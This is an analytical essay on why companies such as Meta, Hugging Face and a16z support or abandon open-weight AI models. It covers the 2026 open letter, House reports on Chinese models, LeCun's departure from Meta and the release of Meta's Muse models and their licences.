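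The appeal to rivalry with China is itself a catch-up argument, made on behalf of a country. On this argument, American politicians should support open models because China is ahead in them. A politician persuaded only by that could lose interest once American models caught up.

### When giving weights away pays

A company can gain from a release in two ways. The first is through complements, products that sell better when another product is cheap or free, as chips do when models are free. The second is through outside improvements, such as tools and research that the company can use. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, describes how this works for Chinese labs: wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. Against these gains the company must set the sales it loses and the help it gives to rivals. Releasing the weights pays when

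gains from complements + outside improvements > lost sales + help to rivals.

The following amounts are invented to illustrate the rule, in millions of dollars:

| | Lab that trails | Same lab once it leads | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements and outside improvements | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Lost sales of model access | 100 | 600 | 0 |
| Help to rivals | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Result of releasing | +150 | −400 | +250 |

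The trailing lab would gain $300 million by releasing its weights and lose $150 million in sales of access to its model, so it releases them. Once it leads, customers would pay far more for access. The loss from releasing rises to $700 million, and the lab keeps the weights to itself, although its managers may believe in openness as much as before. The chip maker sells no access to models, so its result is the same whether its model ranks first or tenth in the world.

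The table leaves out the cost of training. A lab deciding whether to publish a finished model has already spent that money, but a chip maker deciding whether to train a model should do so only if training costs less than the $250 million it expects to gain. Free models could also reduce the chip maker's sales if they hurt the closed labs so badly that those labs bought fewer chips. The gains needn't be commercial, since a government that wants foreign countries to depend on its technology could pay a leading lab enough to make up the $400 million.

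By this reasoning, companies that earn their money from something other than access to models should be the most likely to stay open if they take the lead. AI News (2026) made this point about Nvidia, IBM and Dell, which can sell more hardware or services whichever lab produced the weights. Companies that mainly sell access, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the least likely to publish their best models. A Chinese start-up such as Moonshot AI would be just as unlikely to do so if it took the lead and foreign customers were willing to pay for access. Google and Microsoft are in between, because they rent out computers as well as selling access to models.

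Hugging Face has no frontier model to withhold. It gives most of its service away and charges mainly businesses, for things such as storage and computing. In *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing*, Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed how its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million. The company needs a steady supply of published models, but it can manage without the best one as long as the labs trailing the leader keep publishing. Delangue's support for openness should therefore last no matter who is ahead. Someone in his position would also be expected to support openness, and The Next Web calls his steel argument self-serving.

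The interests of a16z are more mixed. It has invested in closed developers, including OpenAI, and in open-weight ones, including the French company Mistral. It also backs companies that build products on other people's models, such as the coding tool Cursor, an investment that Casado led, according to 20VC's *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025). In April 2026, the day after a16z's paper appeared, two House committee chairmen opened an investigation into Cursor's owner, Anysphere, for building on Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). So a16z has invested in a company that benefits from the same Chinese models a16z warns Washington about. Cheap models help Cursor whoever makes them, but they put pressure on the prices OpenAI can charge.

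### The letter of 24 July 2026

The launch of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that month turned these interests into a public campaign. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Microsoft and 24 other companies and organisations published the open letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Hugging Face and a16z signed it, along with Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Dell, Mistral, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. The signatories also asked for computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and tools.

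Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as sharing a position at odds with advocates of open models. By 3 August the list on Microsoft's website had grown to more than 270 names, including Amazon, AMD and Intel. Signing required little of OpenAI, because the letter does not commit anyone to publishing a model. The signatures show what these companies want the government to do, but they are hardly any evidence of what the companies will do with their own weights.

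Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading American lab that didn't sign. In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about criminals or the Chinese army. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's), and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

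Despite their quarrel, Amodei and the signatories both oppose a general ban and want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter's argument that defenders need comparable models fits cybersecurity much better.

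Of the proposals, compulsory testing would matter most to Delangue and a16z. The owner of a closed model that fails can keep it off the market, add safeguards and monitor customers. But users may be able to remove any safeguard the developer adds to an open model, so if the model fails, the only safe course may be not to publish it. Ramaswamy and Perault could say that this amounts to a ban. Amodei, whose company would gain from having fewer open competitors, could answer that the model really is dangerous.

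### How far does the political support reach?

By autumn, many politicians in Washington supported open models, provided they were American. In September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of their investigation.

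The report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) accepts much of a16z's argument. The chairmen found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance. Their first group of recommendations is about building one. But they also describe China's open releases as a strategy to make other countries dependent, and say that China has begun to charge for what it used to give away. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as the report's examples of companies using the models. DoorDash had signed the July letter.

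The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and then spent years and billions of dollars removing. For many users, the comparison exaggerates the difficulty of switching. Replacing a mobile mast requires a crew, while a company that gets its models through a marketplace can change to another with little effort. The comparison fits better when a company has trained a Chinese model further on its own data and built a product around it. The chairmen also worry that a model may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss, which applies even when a company runs the weights on its own machines.

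Ramaswamy and Perault oppose government bans on the use of open source tools, and they make no exception for Chinese ones. But they also argue that whoever supplies the foundation will shape the values of what others build on it. A member of Congress who believes this has a good reason to make an exception for Chinese tools.

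## How did the advocates respond when Meta became less open?

While Meta published its best models, advocates of openness could cite it as a very rich company that gave away what its competitors sold. In 2025 Meta started to become less open. LeCun, who still worked there, reacted cautiously at first and spoke more plainly after announcing his departure. The known remarks by Delangue, the Open Source Initiative and a16z are about American labs in general, licences and regulation. It is unclear whether any of them directly criticised Meta for becoming less open.

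### From the 2024 essay to the 2025 letter

In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Some of his reasons for openness were matters of principle. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from gathering in a few companies. He also thought openness was safer, because governments and large institutions could run the same generation of models that criminals used, with far more computing power.

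Zuckerberg's other reasons for openness were about Meta's business. He expected competition to stay so close that publishing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage", and Meta, unlike the closed labs, didn't depend on selling access to its models. He also named Apple's control over its own platform as a major reason for wanting an open alternative, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*. These arguments depended on circumstances, since publishing would give away a large advantage if Meta pulled far ahead and would cost it revenue if it began to sell access. Zuckerberg also said on a podcast that year that a big enough change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish.

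Meta released its next family of models, Llama 4, in April 2025, and critics widely panned it. Zuckerberg then built a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who joined as part of Meta's $14.3 billion investment in his data company, Scale AI. In July The New York Times reported that Wang and a few colleagues had discussed abandoning Behemoth, Meta's most powerful open model, and developing a closed one instead. A spokesperson replied that Meta's position on open source was "unchanged" and that the company would keep training a mix of open and closed models.

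In *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, Siegler didn't believe the spokesperson but thought Meta might be right to close its models. Zuckerberg had expected outside developers to improve Llama until competitors couldn't match it, but that hadn't happened. Meta had also asked other companies to help pay for training, but none would pay for a model they could get for free. Siegler noticed that LeCun was reposting messages on X in favour of open source AI. On Threads, which Meta owns, LeCun responded to Zuckerberg's superintelligence announcement with "Big plans".

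On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, about AI that would surpass human abilities. In it he promised that Meta would share the benefits as broadly as possible but be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. On an earnings call the same day, an analyst asked whether his thinking had changed. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reproduces his reply that it hadn't particularly changed, since Meta had never published everything. He said he expected the company to remain a leader in open models. But he also said that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and he wondered whether publishing those was "primarily helping competitors".

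That was a real change from 2024, when he had said that competitors would gain little. The point about size is also weaker than it sounds, because customers don't need to own the hardware for a huge model. Hosting companies can run it and sell access. Those companies would earn money from Meta's work, so his concern about size was partly a concern about competitors too.

Delangue later objected to companies that cite safety for commercial decisions. His objection applies to what was said that day, since the letter mentioned only safety, while Zuckerberg also gave investors the commercial reason on the call.

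### What the other advocates were saying

Delangue made a related complaint on X soon after OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Zuhair reports in *The U.S. Will Be ‘Cooked’ in the AI Industry* that the post was prompted by a 560-billion-parameter model from Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company. Delangue argued that American labs needed to share the science behind their models or lose ground to China. He was criticizing the whole American industry, so the post shouldn't count as a reaction to Zuckerberg's letter.

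The Open Source Initiative had much less reason than LeCun to feel let down. It had been criticising Llama's licence since July 2023.

In its April 2026 paper, a16z blames policy uncertainty for slowing American open releases. This doesn't fit what Zuckerberg said in 2025. When asked directly about open source on the earnings call, he talked about competitors and safety and didn't mention regulation. But a year later he complained that American open models faced hurdles, including less access to training data than Chinese developers had, so a16z's account may explain part of Meta's position.

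### Why LeCun left

In October 2025 Meta cut 600 jobs from its AI unit. The cuts were heavy at FAIR, the fundamental research lab LeCun had founded. On 19 November he told colleagues in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year and start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

LeCun's own explanation was about research. He wanted to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and he thought that an independent company could take this work into industries outside Meta's business. He thanked Zuckerberg and said that Meta would be a partner. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* collects several less friendly reasons:

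- LeCun had trouble getting money for basic research while Meta spent billions on new projects and star hires.
- He considered large language models a dead end, and Meta was betting on them.
- The new management had moved him away from the centre of decisions.
- Meta had tightened its control over what FAIR researchers could publish.
- He criticised the Trump administration, while Zuckerberg supported parts of its economic policy.

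*Départ de Yann LeCun, frustrations de la nouvelle équipe*, from the French newsletter Parlons Futur, reproduces press reports that Meta made LeCun report to Wang, who was 28, and that people at the company worked to keep LeCun away from public events because they couldn't trust him to stay on message. The newsletter's author was also offering readers a chance to invest in LeCun's new company, which is a reason to be a little careful with its account of Meta's troubles.

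The disagreement about language models is the best-supported explanation for LeCun's departure, because it matches what he said he wanted to do next. Bloomberg's reporting about a shortage of resources also supports it. The publication rules are most closely related to openness, but they concerned research papers, not model weights. None of these accounts says that LeCun left because Meta planned to close its models. He had worked there for twelve years, and the company had always kept some of its models private. Insiders said he had already thought about leaving in mid-2025, around the time the discussion of a closed model became public, but they connected this with his team's loss of influence. Openness may well have contributed, but it would be wrong to say he resigned over it.

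On 4 December 2025 LeCun said he expected Meta's open releases to become less systematic, and that the best open language models were by then Chinese. Six days later Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta might keep its next model, codenamed Avocado, closed and sell access to it. According to a report that Parlons Futur reproduced, Wang's team was training Avocado partly by distillation from open-weight models that other companies had released, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen.

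LeCun later said that Meta's leadership had not taken up the idea of a shared global model, which he now pursues through Project Tapestry. His disagreement with the company therefore went beyond whether it should publish finished weights, because his plan would also have required Meta to share decisions about how to train the model.

### What AMI Labs promises to publish

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, started in Paris in January 2026. He is executive chairman, and the chief executive is Alex LeBrun, who had worked under him at Meta. The company builds world models, which learn from video and other sensor data how physical surroundings change, and it hopes to use them in robots, factories and healthcare. Becher (2026) writes in *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* that AMI's policy is to publish research and contribute open source tools while also developing products to license commercially.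 The article, from February, names no model that AMI had released.

This is less than LeCun asks of AI platforms in general, since it leaves AMI free to keep its most valuable models closed. Nabla, the healthcare company that LeBrun used to run, has already secured preferential access to AMI's technology. LeCun can partly defend this, because his case for openness is mostly about assistants that supply people with information, and a model that guides a factory robot doesn't do that. But he also says open source is essential for business and for countries that want technological independence, and those arguments apply to robots too.

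LeBrun estimated that AMI would need about a year to produce anything it could use in a product. Until then, AMI gives up little by releasing papers and tools. Openness will be a harder choice once the company has a model that customers would pay for and investors who had discussed putting in $500 million.

### Meta closes Muse Spark and returns to open weights

Meta released Avocado on 8 April 2026 as a closed model named Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reported that in Meta's own tests it competed with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on many tasks but didn't beat them on every task. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). But in May, Wang said that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release.

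Meta didn't immediately sell access to Muse Spark either. For its first three months, the model worked only inside Meta's own products. Axios' *Meta's AI catch-up effort gets a new look* (2026) noted on 7 July that outside developers still couldn't use it and that the promised open version hadn't appeared. Meta's retreat didn't stop Hugging Face and a16z from campaigning on the same side as the company. All three signed the open letter in defence of open models later in July, when Meta still hadn't published the weights of any Muse model.

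The return began on 10 August with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg, "The Future is for Everyone". He told Axios in an interview (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing. LeCun had been making much the same argument for years. Zuckerberg added that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them. This gives the company a formal way to withhold models as well as publish them.

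On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark that can run on a laptop. Meta used the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard permissive licence without Llama's restrictions. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

Outside observers offered two explanations for this return, neither based on principle. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* pointed to customer demand, since the cost of running AI had surged and businesses wanted more control over their models. The second explanation fits Delangue's forecast about costs and suggests that demand can bring a company back to openness even after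 its leaders have lost some of their enthusiasm for it.

### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

On 12 October Meta introduced its strongest models so far, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Customers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's paid interface and both models through its coding product, Muse Code, but Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) offers no weights to download. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) placed the models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

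Three days later Meta kept its August promise and published Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, explains that Meta gave the model extra safety training because people who download it can run it without the safeguards around Meta's own products. If Muse Spark was unsuitable for release in May because of safety, this training was meant to address that. Lambert estimated that the training lowered the model's score by only about one point on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

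Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable *American* open-weight model. Two Chinese models that had come out in July and August were still ahead of it, as the figures from Artificial Analysis in Aleinikov (2026), in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*, show:

| | Muse Spark Open | GLM 5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence score | 39 | 45 | 44 |
| Cost per task | $0.84 | $2.01 | $2.00 |
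| Output tokens per second | 102 | 67 | 43 |

Muse Spark Open costs less than GLM 5.3 mainly because it writes about half as many tokens, not because each token is cheaper. For a business with a lot of fairly routine work, the savings could easily matter more than six points on an index. Lambert expected the model to attract many users, since Western open models draw far more users than Chinese models of similar size and quality. He estimated that the week's releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

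The licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. Products must display a "Built with" notice, users must accept a list of forbidden uses, and the terms also cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it. Larger companies need a separate agreement with Meta. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month across a company's whole business, while Aleinikov says it is $20 million in revenue and applies to businesses that sell access to the model. Kimi K3's licence has a similar threshold. GLM 5.3's licence is practically the MIT licence for any company with less than $10 billion in revenue.

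These restrictions fail the Open Source Initiative's test for the same reason as Llama's, but they have a different commercial aim. Llama's user limit affected only Meta's largest rivals, while a $20 million threshold can apply to a fairly ordinary hosting company. Lambert explains that developers use such clauses to get a share of the revenue when others resell access to their models. A company can therefore publish its weights and still charge for some of their use, which partly addresses the worry about "helping competitors" that Zuckerberg raised in 2025.

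Lambert, who wants American open models to succeed, welcomed the release but criticised its licence. He thought many users would ignore the terms and Meta would pursue only the worst violations, but he considered a complicated, non-standard licence an unnecessary risk for a lab trying to win users back. It is unclear what LeCun, Delangue, the Initiative or a16z thought of the release.

### Why would a company close its models while it trailed?

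The catch-up explanation fits October 2026 well. Meta withheld the weights of its models that were close to the best in the world and published those of Muse Spark 1.2, which was weaker than both Muse Wonder and the leading Chinese open models. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market when Zuckerberg promised in August to publish its weights, and publishing them then would have been a stronger sign of commitment. By the time Meta did so, it had replaced the model with Muse Spark 1.3 and then Muse Wonder. The extra safety training may account for some of the delay.

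The same explanation fits April 2026 badly. Meta was behind and its previous model had flopped, so it should have published Muse Spark to win back developers. Defenders of the explanation can reply that companies act on the position they expect to hold, and Meta was spending enormous sums to take the lead. That is plausible, but nearly every lab hopes to lead one day, so defenders could use the same reply to excuse almost any lab's decision to keep a model closed.

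A better explanation is that Meta's business plan changed before its rank did. While Meta had no plans to sell access to its models, publishing Llama cost it hardly any sales. Once it wanted a model that customers would pay for, as Bloomberg reported in December 2025, it had future sales to protect, even in fifth place. Outside developers had also improved Llama less than Zuckerberg had hoped, so the benefits of publishing looked smaller. Like the catch-up explanation, this one assumes that companies follow their interests, but it drops the claim that rank determines those interests.

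LeCun can read the same events as support for his position, since his forecast did not depend on Meta. Open models improved greatly during the year or so that Meta held back, because Chinese labs kept publishing. The episode also strengthens his case for Project Tapestry, since countries that had built on Llama found that one chief executive could change the terms of their supply. But most of the companies that filled the gap were also behind the best closed labs, so the catch-up explanation would predict their releases too.

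Of the advocates, Delangue perhaps has the least to explain. He recommends small releases like Muse Glimmer to companies with closed models, and Meta's release of Muse Spark Open went further than he asks.
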